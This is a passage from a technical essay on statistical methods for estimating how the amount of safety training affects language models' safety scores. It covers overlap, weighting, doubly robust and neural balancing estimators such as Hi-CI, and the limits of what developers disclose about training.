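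Zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence. If developers with moderate compute all used a moderate dose, while those with the most and the least compute used either very little safety data or a lot, dose and compute could be uncorrelated but still related. Balancing the means removes the bias if the score is linear in the covariates. In the simulations by Fong and colleagues, every method failed when both the dose and the score depended on the square of a covariate that the analyst had included only as a linear term.

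The search for weights can also find no solution, especially with many covariates or covariates that strongly predict the dose. In that case, Fong and colleagues allow some imbalance and penalise it. *Entropy Balancing for Continuous Treatments* removes the correlations between covariates and dose by solving a convex optimisation problem. This is faster and avoids stopping at a local optimum that isn't the best solution, but the problem may still have no solution.

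The newest method of this kind, from Sengupta and Imai's (2026) *Balancing Covariates for Continuous Treatments by Exploiting Continuity*, divides the range of doses into narrow bins and balances chosen functions of the covariates, such as log compute and its square, within each bin. It requires the average score at any dose to be a weighted sum of these functions, with coefficients that change continuously with the dose. If that holds and the noise in the scores is equally large everywhere, the estimator's variance in large samples is no higher than that of weighting by the true density, even though the analyst doesn't know that density.

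Exact balance is generally possible when every bin has more units than there are functions to balance. Sengupta and Imai recommend about n^0.51 bins. For 40 language models, this gives six or seven bins of about six models each, enough to balance a constant and perhaps four training choices. With more choices, the analyst must accept some imbalance, which their method also allows.

### Using both models at once

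Doubly robust estimation combines a regression for the score with a density for the dose, and gives the right curve in large samples if either one is correct. Kennedy and colleagues construct a "pseudo-outcome" for each variant:

ξᵢ = wᵢ (Yᵢ − m̂(Tᵢ, Xᵢ)) + (1/n) Σⱼ m̂(Tᵢ, Xⱼ)

The first term is the outcome regression's error for variant i, multiplied by that variant's stabilised weight. The second term is the outcome-regression estimate at the dose that variant i received. The analyst then fits a smooth curve to the pseudo-outcomes as a function of the dose. The weighted errors average to zero if m is correct, whatever the weights, and they cancel any bias in m if the weights are correct.

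The protection has a price in small samples. Kennedy and colleagues simulated a yes-or-no outcome with four covariates and compared the estimators' typical errors, in percentage points:

| Units | Regression, correct | Regression, wrong | Doubly robust, both correct | Doubly robust, only the dose model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
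| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

With 10,000 units, the doubly robust estimator's error is a third of the wrong regression's, but with 100 units even the wrong regression has a smaller error. The simulation covers only one set-up, but studies of released models are far closer to the top row than to the bottom one, and I see little reason to expect double robustness to make their estimates reliable.

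Estimating a curve of unknown shape also takes more data than estimating a slope. Only variants with doses near t help estimate the score at t. A wider neighbourhood includes more of them but smooths out detail in the curve. With the best width, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), so halving it takes 5.7 times as many variants, compared with four times for a slope. Kennedy and colleagues show that errors in the two fitted models add a further term equal to the product of those errors, so the estimated curve can still be good when both fits are mediocre.

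This product is what makes machine learning usable here, since flexible methods converge slowly. Colangelo and Lee (2020), in *Double Debiased Machine Learning Nonparametric Inference with Continuous Treatments*, estimate the curve at dose t by averaging

m̂(t, Xᵢ) + K(Tᵢ − t) / p̂(t | Xᵢ) × (Yᵢ − m̂(t, Xᵢ))

over all variants, where K is a smoothing function that gives weight only to doses near t. They fit m̂ and p̂ with methods such as random forests or neural networks. Each variant's predictions come from fits to a part of the sample that excludes it, a technique called cross-fitting, so a network that has memorised a variant's score can't pass that off as a good prediction. *Automatic Double Machine Learning for Continuous Treatment Effects* (2021) goes a step further and estimates the whole correction term directly, using a penalised regression called the Lasso, so the analyst does not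 have to estimate a density and then divide by it.

Other successors need less data because they assume more about the curve. *A nonparametric doubly robust test for a continuous treatment effect* (2022) describes a method that requires the curve to be monotone, meaning that it only rises or only falls. This assumption is plausible if the score is the share of harmful requests a model declines, but much less plausible if the score also penalises refusing harmless ones.

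### Why overlap weakens as covariates accumulate

All of these estimators rely on overlap, and the proofs usually need a stronger version than the adjustment formula does, in which the density p(t | x) never falls below some fixed positive number. Kennedy and colleagues call this a particularly strong assumption for continuous treatments. Each kind of unit needs some chance of receiving every dose in the range, rather than just the two options of a yes-or-no treatment.

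A developer that uses one standard recipe violates the overlap assumption almost by definition. If it adds the same 10,000 safety examples to every model, comparing those models cannot show the effect of adding 2,000 or 50,000. Small accidental differences in dose, perhaps from removing duplicates, would still let the software produce an estimate. But that estimate would depend on differences of a few hundred examples, and any other difference between the models could outweigh their effect.

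Each additional recorded training choice makes the dose more predictable, which makes overlap harder to satisfy. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, prove how restrictive the assumption becomes for a treatment with two levels. Suppose every unit has at least a 10 percent chance of each level, and half of the units receive each. The average gap between the groups' covariate means can then be at most 0.84 standard deviations with 10 uncorrelated covariates, and at most 0.27 with 100. As the number of covariates grows without limit, the average gap must shrink to zero, so the groups must be nearly balanced before any adjustment.

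The theorem extends to a continuous dose. If every dose in the range has at least some positive minimum density whatever the covariates, then every variant has at least some minimum chance of a dose above the median and of one below it, so the bound applies to those two groups.

The bound is looser when covariates are strongly correlated, as training choices may well be. Parameter count, training tokens and compute largely reflect one budget, so recording all three may reduce overlap only slightly more than recording one. A sparse rule for setting the dose also helps. If the dose depends on only three of the recorded choices, overlap in those three is enough. But the analyst has to know that the rule is sparse, and developers rarely explain how they set the dose.

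The standard remedy is to drop the variants without good counterparts, but this can remove most of the sample. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of units with at least a 10 percent chance of each dose level is at most ten times the error rate of the best possible classifier of dose level. If a classifier can use the recorded choices to predict with 98 percent accuracy whether a model's dose was high or low, at most a fifth of the models qualify, or eight in a set of 40. The estimate then describes only models like those that remain, unless the effect is the same for all models.

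### What weak overlap costs

For a regression with a straight-line dose effect, the cost has a simple formula. Let R² be the share of the variation in dose that the covariates explain, s the standard deviation of the dose, and σ the noise left in the score after adjustment. The standard error of the dose coefficient is approximately

σ / (s √n √(1 − R²))

With σ fixed, the covariates therefore multiply the standard error by 1/√(1 − R²). In the compute example, R² is 0.64 and the multiplier is 1.7, so offsetting it takes 2.8 times as many models. At an R² of 0.95, the multiplier is 4.5 and offsetting it takes 20 times as many. In the example with two developers and four models, the developer fixed effects give an R² of 64/65 and a multiplier of 8.

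A covariate that also predicts the score reduces σ, so the net loss of precision can be smaller. If adjusting for compute halved σ, the estimate at an R² of 0.64 would be slightly more precise than without the adjustment. A covariate that predicts only the dose does not reduce σ. Even irrelevant covariates reduce precision in small samples, because ten training choices with no connection to the dose would explain about 26 percent of its variation among 40 models by chance.

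Stabilised weights fail much sooner. Let dose and compute be jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Given compute of x, the dose is then normal with mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ². The average weight is 1, so the variance of the weights is finite only if the average *squared* weight is. For variants with compute x, that average is

E[w² | X = x] = ∫ p(t)² / p(t | x) dt = (1 − ρ²) / √(1 − 2ρ²) × exp( ρ²x² / (1 − 2ρ²) )

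provided that ρ² is below 1/2; otherwise the integral is already infinite. The exponential grows as compute becomes more extreme in either direction. Meanwhile, variants with extreme compute become rarer, in proportion to exp(−x²/2). The overall average is finite only if the rarity wins, which requires

ρ² / (1 − 2ρ²) < 1/2, or |ρ| < 0.5

Below that limit, averaging over x gives E[w²] = (1 − ρ²) / √(1 − 4ρ²), which becomes infinite at a correlation of 0.5. With several covariates, R² replaces ρ² in this formula, so weighting fails once the covariates explain a quarter of the variation in dose.

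Since noise in a weighted average grows with the average squared weight, n weighted variants are worth roughly n/E[w²] equally weighted ones:

| Correlation of dose and compute | R² | Multiplier of the regression's standard error | Effective share of the sample with stabilised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 1.05 | 88% |
| 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 71% |
| 0.49 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 26% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0 |
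| 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.67 | 0 |

Any actual sample has finite weights, so the software gives no warning that their theoretical variance is infinite. Instead, one or two variants dominate the estimate. At a correlation of 0.8, a variant with compute two standard deviations above average and the dose typical of such compute gets a weight of 0.17. A variant with the same compute but only an average dose gets a weight of 21, equal to the combined weight of 126 of the typical ones. The estimate changes abruptly when such a variant enters the sample.

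In this example every dose is possible at every level of compute, so overlap holds in the weak sense, but the density has no positive minimum. The regression still works here because it assumes that the dose has the same straight-line effect at every level of compute, so the estimated score of a high-compute, low-dose model doesn't have to come from the few that exist. That assumption makes the standard error smaller, but the standard error doesn't show whether the assumption is false.

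### Estimating the effect of a small shift

A developer deciding whether to add 10 percent more safety data does not need the whole curve. A *modified treatment policy* changes each unit's observed dose by a fixed rule, which may depend on its covariates. The simplest rule adds an amount δ to every dose, and its effect is

E[Y(T + δ)] − E[Y]

Estimating the effect of raising each variant's dose by δ requires much less overlap than estimating the full dose-response curve. Each variant only needs others with similar covariates whose dose is higher by δ. Suppose developer A's doses range from 1,000 to 3,000 examples and developer B's from 8,000 to 10,000. The data contain no models at 5,000 examples and none from developer A at 9,000. But adding 500 examples to every model keeps nearly all of them within their own developer's range, and the policy can leave unchanged any model within 500 examples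 of the top of that range. The average effect of this policy can be estimated without any assumption about doses between 3,000 and 8,000.

In the normal example, the weight for a shift is p(T − δ | X) / p(T | X), and its average square is exp(δ² / (1 − ρ²)), where δ is measured in standard deviations of the dose. This is finite for any correlation ρ below 1. At a correlation of 0.8, where stabilised weights are useless, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations leaves an effective sample size of 89 percent of the original. A shift of 0.6 leaves 37 percent, and a shift of 1.2 leaves less than 2 percent. Whether a shift is small enough therefore depends on how much the dose varies among similar models.

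A shift also makes balancing easier. Sengupta and Imai explain that it defines an explicit target sample, made up of the same units with their altered doses, and that the analyst can choose weights that make the observed sample resemble that target.

A related approach *tilts* the distribution of doses. It multiplies the density p(t | x) by exp(λt), with λ positive, and rescales it, which makes higher doses more likely without assigning any dose that was impossible before. If the dose is normally distributed given the covariates, this raises its mean by λ times its variance given the covariates. If a developer always uses the same dose, the tilt leaves that dose unchanged. The tilt thus avoids the overlap problem by changing doses least for the developers whose doses vary least, so anyone interested in those developers will learn little from it.

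Shifts and tilts still require exchangeability. In the compute-and-tuning example, unrecorded tuning biases the estimated effect of a small shift by the same proportion as the slope. The estimated effects of small shifts can't be summed to get the effect of a large one, because each estimate describes models near their present doses.

### Model families and the effective sample

Kennedy and colleagues, Colangelo and Lee, and Sengupta and Imai all assume that units are independent, but models from one family are not. They often share pretraining text, a base model, a safety dataset and the people who tuned them, so if one scores five points higher on safety than predicted, the others probably score higher than predicted too.

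How much this matters depends on how the doses vary. Suppose every family has k models. Let c_Y be the correlation between the unexplained scores of two siblings, and c_T the correlation between their doses after adjustment for the covariates. Ignoring the families understates the variance of the dose coefficient by a factor of about

1 + (k − 1) c_T c_Y

Suppose 40 models come from eight families of five, and c_Y = 0.5. If each family has a single dose, c_T is 1 and the factor is 3, so the 40 models are worth about 13 independent ones. Adding models to these families would help little, because the eight families would never be worth more than 16 independent models, however many models each contains. If the covariates also explain 64 percent of the variation in dose, the 40 models are worth about as much as 5 independent ones whose dose is unrelated to their covariates.

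When doses vary freely within families, c_T is near zero and clustering barely increases the variance. If every family covers the same range of doses, c_T is slightly negative, and comparing models in the same family cancels the part of the scores they share. With c_Y at 0.5, the variance is half what it would be for unrelated models. This reduction is the best argument for developer fixed effects, but it applies only where developers varied the dose.

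The usual correction is to cluster standard errors by family or to resample whole families in a bootstrap. With only eight families, both methods are unreliable and typically give standard errors that are too small. Cross-fitting also has to keep each family together. If the analyst splits models at random, a flexible regression can predict a held-out model's score from its siblings in the training data, and its prediction errors will look smaller than they would for a new family. Holding out all of a developer's models fixes this but rules out developer fixed effects, because the training data then has no models from which to estimate that developer's intercept.

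## Neural networks that decorrelate the dose from the covariates

Weighting changes how much each variant counts, whereas a neural network can change the covariates themselves, replacing the recorded training choices with a shorter list of numbers learned so that the list no longer predicts the dose. This is attractive when there are thousands of covariates, too many to balance one at a time. *Hi-CI* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) presents a network of this kind for data with many covariates and many treatments. The network does well in the paper's simulations, but the approach is flawed because numbers that carry no information about the dose cannot correct for anything that influenced the dose.

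### How Hi-CI works

In Hi-CI, each unit receives one of K types of treatment at one of E dose levels. In the NEWS data that Sharma and colleagues use, a unit is a news item described by 2,870 word counts. The type is the device on which people read it, the dose is the viewing time, and the outcome is the reader's opinion. For language models, the type could be refusal training or output-focused training, and the dose could be the number of training examples.

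One half of the network is an autoencoder. Its encoder Φ compresses a unit's covariates x into a shorter list of numbers Φ(x), called a representation, and its decoder Ψ tries to rebuild x from that list. Three terms steer its training:

1. The cross-entropy term is L_ce = −Σₖ p(Tₖ) log p(Tₖ | Φ(x)). Here p(Tₖ) is the share of all units that received type k, and p(Tₖ | Φ(x)) is the probability of type k according to a logistic regression on the representation. The term is smallest when the two are equal, so that knowing the representation does not help to predict the treatment.
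2. The reconstruction term L_ae is the average squared difference between x and Ψ(Φ(x)). It penalises the encoder for losing information.
3. The mixed-norm term L₂,₁ compares group means. For every pair of types, it takes the mean representation of the units that received one type, subtracts the mean for the other, and measures the length of the difference. It then adds up the lengths, scaled by the number of pairs and the size of the representation.

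The other half predicts the outcome from the representation and the treatment type. It has a separate branch for each dose level, and each branch learns an embedding, which places treatments with similar effects close together. Its error L_RMSE is the root mean squared difference between predicted and observed outcomes. The two halves train together on the combined loss

L = L_ce + β L_ae + γ L₂,₁ + λ L_RMSE

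where β, γ and λ set the weight of each term.

The cross-entropy and mixed-norm terms overlap more than is apparent from their formulas. The representation is useless to a logistic regression with an intercept for predicting the treatment group if and only if all groups have the same mean representation, which is also when the mixed norm is zero. Neither term would detect a difference between two groups with the same average compute but very different spreads. Hi-CI therefore removes correlation between treatment and representation without making them independent.

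### Results in simulated data

Sharma and colleagues tested Hi-CI on simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effects. Their synthetic data always contain five confounders, plus a varying number of irrelevant covariates. The NEWS data combine real word counts with simulated treatments and outcomes. Most tests use 10,000 units. The figures below are errors in the estimated average effect, as a fraction of the true effect.

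With 35 treatment types in the synthetic data, the error rose from 0.074 with 10 covariates (0.1 percent of the sample size) to 0.156 with 100 and 0.176 with 1,000 (10 percent). The last 900 covariates were irrelevant and added little error, which is a strength. On NEWS, the errors were much larger, ranging from 0.39 to 0.62 in tests with 10 to 100 types, so an estimated average effect was typically wrong by around half.

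Sharma and colleagues tested the loss without the mixed norm and without the cross-entropy. On the synthetic data with 35 types, the error was 0.169 without the mixed norm, 0.099 without the cross-entropy and 0.074 with both. The full loss gave the smallest error on seven of eight datasets. The exception was NEWS with 100 types, where its error was 0.507, slightly worse than that of either reduced version. Every version kept the reconstruction term, so the ablation does not show what that term contributes.

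The main competitors were Perfect Match, which pairs each unit with similar units that received other treatments, and MultiMBNN, which combines matching with balancing:

| Data | Treatment types | Perfect Match | MultiMBNN | Hi-CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 4 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic | 100 | 1.12 | 1.29 | 0.18 |
| NEWS | 4 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| NEWS | 100 | 1.99 | 2.20 | 0.51 |

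Hi-CI performs best in every row, but the table does not show that decorrelation is the reason. Both competitors train a separate branch for each treatment type. With 100 types and 10,000 units, each branch trains on about 100 units, while Hi-CI shares information across similar treatments. A fairer test of decorrelation would compare Hi-CI with its own outcome network trained on the raw covariates. Sharma and colleagues report this comparison only for synthetic data with 10 types, where the full network had the lower error.

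### The dose is the part Hi-CI does not decorrelate

Hi-CI divides a continuous dose into levels, between 3 and 10 in the tests. Sharma and colleagues designed it assuming that confounding affects the type of treatment but not the dose level, and the loss has no term connecting the representation to the dose level. This assumption doesn't suit safety-training intensity, where the main concern is confounding of the dose level. A developer with more compute may well use the same type of safety training as other developers, but more of it.

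They did run one test in which the covariates influenced the dose too. On synthetic data with 25 types, the error in the average dosage effect was 0.12 with three dose levels, 0.11 with six, 0.12 with eight and 0.16 with ten. They conclude that Hi-CI can handle confounded doses. The errors are reasonably small, but the test has no matching run with unconfounded doses and no comparison with a method that ignores the confounding, so we can't tell how much bias there was to remove. If Hi-CI did remove some, the likely reason is that the representation still contained the confounders, so the outcome network could adjust for them by ordinary regression.

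Hi-CI also beat DRNet, an earlier network for continuous doses, on NEWS. With two treatment types, the typical error in the dose-response curves was 6.2 for Hi-CI and 7.7 for DRNet. With sixteen, the errors were 8.7 and 10.2. The covariates did not influence the dose level in those data, so the comparison doesn't show which network is more accurate when the dose is confounded.

An analyst could work around this design by treating each range of doses as a separate treatment type, so that the decorrelation terms would apply to the dose. But the dose could still rise with compute within each range, and each range would contain few models. Hi-CI had at least 100 units per type in these tests, while sorting 40 released language models into five ranges would leave an average of eight per range.

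### What happens when decorrelation succeeds

Sharma and colleagues want the representation to be both independent of the dose and lossless. These goals conflict even if all the problems above are solved. If a decoder can recover the covariates exactly, the covariates are a function of the representation. Any function of something independent of the dose is also independent of the dose, so the covariates must have been independent of the dose from the start, with no confounding to remove.

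Hi-CI can partly avoid this conflict because it compares only group means. A flexible encoder might equalise the means and still keep all the information about compute. The outcome network could then adjust for compute as usual, so this would do no harm, but the decorrelation terms would not have helped.

The harm comes when the representation really is independent of the dose. Put Φ in place of X in the adjustment formula:

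E_Φ[ E[Y | T = t, Φ] ] = E[ E[Y | T = t, Φ] | T = t ] = E[Y | T = t]

The first step holds because Φ is independent of the dose, so it has the same distribution among variants with dose t as among all variants. The second step averages the group averages at dose t, which gives the raw average score at that dose. A fully decorrelated representation therefore returns the unadjusted dose-response curve, however much other information it preserves.

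In the compute-and-tuning example, compute is the only recorded choice. If dose and compute are jointly normal, the distribution of any non-constant function of compute changes with the dose. The only representation independent of the dose is therefore a constant, which has the same value for every variant. Adjusting for a constant has no effect, so the slope goes back from 0.53 to the raw 0.72.

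Partial decorrelation gives up part of the adjustment. Suppose the encoder must squeeze compute and some irrelevant training choice into a single number, and a fraction k of that number's variance comes from compute. The slope adjusted for this number is (0.72 − 0.528k) / (1 − 0.64k):

| Share of the representation's variance due to compute | Its correlation with the dose | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
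| 100% | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.72 |

At a share of 50 percent, the representation is still substantially correlated with the dose, but nearly three quarters of the bias that adjustment had removed has returned.

Although compute affects the safety score, the prediction term does little to keep it in the representation, because the outcome network also sees the dose, which stands in for most of the missing compute. Dose and compute together explain 54 percent of the variation in safety scores, and the dose alone explains 52 percent. An encoder that discards compute entirely therefore loses only two percentage points of explained variation, and it satisfies the decorrelation terms perfectly. The analyst also cannot choose β and λ by comparing the estimated effects with the true ones, because the true effects are unknown in real data.

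### What a representation can safely discard

Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) named this problem in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*. They study binary treatments and sort covariates by what each one affects. A representation can safely drop pure noise and covariates that affect only the treatment, such as the date a labeling contract ran out. If it drops part of a confounder, the estimated effect is generally biased even with unlimited data. A representation can lose this information if it has too few dimensions or if the balancing is too strong.

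In their experiments, balancing increased errors on one dataset and reduced them on another. They measured how often a network's recommendation to treat or not differed from the best choice. On a dataset built from images of handwritten digits, a network without balancing was wrong 11 percent of the time, and a strongly balanced version was wrong 31 percent of the time. On IHDP, a dataset about infants in an early-childhood programme, the same strength of balancing reduced the error rate from 2.9 to 1.8 percent.

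Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2025) give a possible explanation in *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities*. Balancing squeezes together the regions where treated and untreated units differ most. This reduces noise and does no harm if the outcome and the treatment effect vary little within those regions. The researchers think that condition can be assumed for only one of the datasets in their experiments, IHDP, and they conclude that balancing can't generally replace doubly robust estimation. On 77 benchmark datasets, they added a doubly robust second stage to an unbalanced network. This stage improved the estimated effects in 69 percent of runs when it used the learned representation, compared with 19 percent when it used the raw covariates. The gain from using the representation came from compressing the covariates, not from hiding the treatment.

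A formula for the trade-off appears in Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap*, again for a yes-or-no treatment. They measure poor overlap by how unevenly the treated and untreated groups are spread over the values of a representation. Any representation has at least as much overlap as the original covariates, and a constant has perfect overlap. The price is a possible bias, whose size is at most

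√(outcome information lost) × √(overlap gained)

The outcome information lost is how much expected outcomes vary among untreated units with the same representation. If it is zero, the bias is zero regardless of overlap. The safest way to improve overlap is therefore to keep everything that predicts the outcome and drop covariates that predict only the treatment. In one setting with normally distributed covariates, Clivio and colleagues prove that a representation built to predict the outcome has the best overlap in a family of bias-free representations. Erasing whatever predicts the treatment is the opposite approach. Dropping covariates that predict only the treatment doesn't help in the compute example, because the one recorded choice affects both the dose and the score and has to stay.

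Hospital data suggest that balancing erases the covariates that matter most. *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (2026) measured how well each clinical variable could be reconstructed with and without balancing. Balancing mainly affected variables that correlate with treatment, and confounders would be among these. It barely affected variables with little direct influence on treatment, such as magnesium and cholesterol. One balancing method lost information about respiratory rate and level of consciousness. The paper's stochastic alternative preserved these two variables better than an unbalanced encoder did, so the loss depends on the balancing method as well as on the aim of balancing.

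### Decorrelating by reweighting

Reweighting also makes the dose independent of the covariates, but without removing the confounder. In the compute example, compute still raises the safety score in the weighted sample but no longer differs between doses, so the slope is the adjusted 0.53. An encoder only removes compute from the representation, and the dose remains as closely tied to compute as before.

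Liu, Park and Chen (2026), in *Weighted Spline-Expanded Networks with Distributional Balancing for Continuous Treatment Effects*, combine this kind of decorrelation with a neural network, WSENet. Their procedure has three parts:

1. Choose nonnegative weights that make the *distance covariance* between dose and covariates as small as possible. Distance covariance is zero only if two variables are independent, so it also detects relationships that an ordinary correlation misses. Two penalties keep the weighted distributions of the dose and of the covariates close to the original ones.
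2. Train a network to predict the outcome, with each unit's squared error multiplied by its weight. The dose enters through splines, which are smooth curves joined end to end, so the estimated dose-response curve has no jumps.
3. Add a correction based on the weighted prediction errors, which makes the estimate doubly robust.

The method avoids one source of extreme weights because it doesn't estimate the density of the dose or divide by it. But it still needs overlap. At the example's correlation of 0.8, ideal stabilised weights have infinite variance, and weights for a real sample must either rely heavily on a few unusual variants or leave some dependence between the dose and the covariates.

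Liu and colleagues ran into a version of this problem, in which good balance alone was not enough. On the IHDP data with 25 covariates, WSENet had an error of 0.96 without the correction, because the weights emphasised regions where the network had few observations to learn from. With the correction, the error was 0.29.

Some methods both transform the covariates and reweight the samples. *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (2020) derives error bounds for an invertible representation combined with weights. The invertible representation keeps all the information in the covariates, and the weights can correct the imbalance.

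### How the networks compare

Most neural estimators for continuous doses do not try to remove information about the dose from the representation. *Sources of Gain* (Bockel-Rickermann, Vanderschueren and colleagues, 2024) describes the three that later work usually uses as baselines. DRNet divides the dose range into intervals and trains a separate output for each, so its dose-response curves can jump where two intervals meet. SCIGAN trains a generator to produce plausible outcomes at doses a unit did not receive, then learns from the completed data as if someone had assigned the doses at random. VCNet has weights that change smoothly with the dose.

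Later methods put more effort into balance. ADMIT learns a reweighting network, while ACFR trains its representation against an adversary, which brings it closer to Hi-CI. Liu and colleagues compared all of these on simulated outcomes for 200 infants from IHDP. Lower numbers mean a more accurate average dose-response curve:

| Method | Main way of handling confounding | Error with 10 covariates | Error with 25 covariates |
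|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized propensity score | Weights from an estimated density | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| DRNet | Outcome prediction | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| SCIGAN | Invented outcomes at other doses | 1.71 | 1.52 |
| VCNet | Outcome prediction with a density model | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| ADMIT | Learned weights | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| ACFR | Balanced representation | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| WSENet, corrected | Distance-covariance weights | 0.34 | 0.29 |

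With 25 covariates, weighting by the older generalized propensity score beat DRNet, SCIGAN, VCNet and ADMIT. Neural networks can't be relied on to do better with 200 units, and studies of released language models have fewer. WSENet did much better than the other methods, but that result comes from the paper that introduces it.

Another 2026 benchmark, in *Causal Foundation Models with Continuous Treatments* by Stith, Barath and colleagues, gives a different ranking. They tested methods on six simulated or partly simulated datasets with 4,428 to 10,000 units each. Their own entry, CCPFN, is a single network that they trained in advance on a wide variety of artificial datasets with known effects. Given a new dataset, it outputs dose-response curves without further training. CCPFN had the best average rank for accuracy on individual curves, at 2.8. Three general-purpose networks for prediction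 on tabular data, which do no balancing and treat the dose as one more column, followed at 3.3, 3.5 and 4.3. ADMIT also averaged 4.3, ahead of SCIGAN at 5.0 and the generalized propensity score at 6.8.

DRNet and VCNet gave no meaningful curve estimates in this benchmark, although VCNet was among the better methods in Liu and colleagues' test with 10 covariates. One comparison scored estimates of the average curve, and the other scored estimates of individual curves. Tuning may also matter. Stith and colleagues chose each network's settings by its training loss, because an analyst with real data could not check the true curves. The ranking also depends on the task. For picking each unit's best dose, ADMIT came first with an average rank of 2.2, while CCPFN's average rank was 6.0.

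A deeper reason not to read these rankings as evidence about confounding is that confounding added little difficulty on four popular benchmarks. In nearly 1,500 runs on them, Bockel-Rickermann and colleagues first made all doses equally common, then made some doses rarer but still random, and finally let the covariates influence the dose. On a benchmark built from cancer patients' gene data, VCNet's error rose from 0.33 to 0.60 when some doses became rare, and stayed at 0.60 when they added confounding. A standard network's error rose from 3.20 to 5.33, then fell slightly to 5.30. A simple regression tree was the most accurate of the eight methods on the fully confounded data.

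Every method received all the confounders as inputs, and on these benchmarks ordinary prediction seems to have been enough to adjust for them. Bockel-Rickermann and colleagues then built a harder dataset in which a higher dose helps some units and harms others, and the dose a unit receives depends on which kind it is. Confounding increased every method's error on this dataset, and VCNet's architecture seemed to help. If safety data helps some base models and mostly causes over-refusal in others, and developers choose the dose accordingly, comparisons of language models would resemble this harder dataset.

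### A choice nobody recorded

All of these networks require recorded covariates that include every confounder, or at least block every path through which a confounder could act. The method in *Multiple Treatments Causal Effects Estimation with Task Embeddings and Balanced Representation Learning* (2025), which resembles Hi-CI in its treatment embeddings and pairwise balancing, has the same requirement. A larger network or a better loss would not remove it, because the two worlds described earlier, in which the dose has an effect of 0.20 or 0.53, produce identical data on compute, dose and safety. Any network trained on those data will produce the same estimate in both worlds, so the estimate must be wrong in at least one.

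Training on a vast range of other problems doesn't help with this either. Stith and colleagues generated CCPFN's artificial datasets so that the covariates always include every confounder. The network's answers for any real dataset therefore depend on the same assumption, and Stith and colleagues point out that nobody can verify it in practice.

Liu and colleagues give a real example of what can go wrong. They used WSENet to estimate how fine-particle air pollution affects deaths from heart disease across US counties, adjusting for income, education, housing and access to healthcare. The estimated death rate rises with pollution up to about 10 micrograms per cubic metre and then falls, in a smooth curve with narrow confidence bands. Taken literally, this means that cleaning up the air somewhat in the dirtiest counties would increase deaths from heart disease. Liu and colleagues suggest that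 the harm may level off, that polluted counties may have better hospitals, or that regional differences missing from the data may be responsible. They warn that estimates can stay biased even when the measured covariates look well balanced.

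## Measuring safety-training intensity, compute and safety in released models

All the estimators so far treat the dose, the covariates and the safety score as known. For most released models, outsiders don't know the dose, have only a rough estimate of the compute, and must choose among dozens of safety tests that rank the same models differently. Errors in these numbers can bias the estimated effect even if the analyst has found every confounder.

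### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the drop may come from new indicators and newly included companies, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute for the 2024 edition (6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations) but not for the 2025 one. Training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

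None of the 100 indicators covers the amount of safety training. The closest ones cover the size of the training data, its mix of domains, the safety measures applied in post-training, and the developer's evaluation of those measures. A company could meet all of these without disclosing how much safety training it did. No indicator specifically covers tuning either, although released training code would reveal some of it.

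Developers that release a model's weights do not always disclose how they trained it. Among developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30. Meta described its safety data for Llama 3 in a long report, but it released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. An analyst comparing the two generations therefore can't tell how the intensity of safety training changed.

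A few projects publish nearly everything. Anyone can count the safety examples in the post-training data of Olmo 3. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, also shares its experiments as they run, including those that fail, which reduces selective publication. This openness lets researchers measure the amount of safety training accurately, but only a handful of teams made these models, so the training recipes vary little.

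Excluding every model with an unknown dose can itself introduce bias. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclose much more than other companies do. These companies' customers may also want more cautious models. If developers tend to publish a dose when the safety results look good, the sample depends on the outcome, just as it does when they release only their best variants.

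### Four measures of the dose

An analyst who has a developer's full records still has to decide what to count:

| Measure | What it counts | Input or result |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Distinct safety examples in the training data | Input |
| Optimisation steps | Updates to the model's weights that use safety data | Input |
| Share of post-training compute | Computation spent on safety data, divided by all computation in post-training | Input, relative to other training |
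| Distance from the base model | How far the finished model's weights or answers differ from the base model's | Result |

These measures can rank two models differently by amount of safety training. Suppose developer P mixes 10,000 safety examples into 2 million others and trains on the data once, while developer Q mixes 5,000 into 100,000 others and trains on the data four times. P has twice as many distinct safety examples. Counting repeats, however, Q trains on 20,000 safety examples and P on 10,000, so with equal batch sizes Q does twice as much updating on safety data. If every example takes the same compute to process, safety takes up nearly 5 percent of Q's post-training compute and about 0.5 percent of P's, roughly a tenfold difference.

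The right measure of intensity depends on the decision it will inform. A company deciding how much safety data to buy needs the effect of the number of examples, with the number of passes held fixed. The safety share is harder to interpret because it also changes when other training changes. If P added 2 million mathematics problems, its safety share would halve even though its safety training stayed the same. A regression on the share would then mix the effect of safety data with the effect of mathematics data.

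Reinforcement learning makes counting even harder. The model writes many answers to each prompt, and a reward model or other checker grades them, so there may be no fixed set of examples to count. One could reasonably count prompts, graded answers or training steps, but a single number for the dose would also have to combine that count with the number of examples from supervised fine-tuning.

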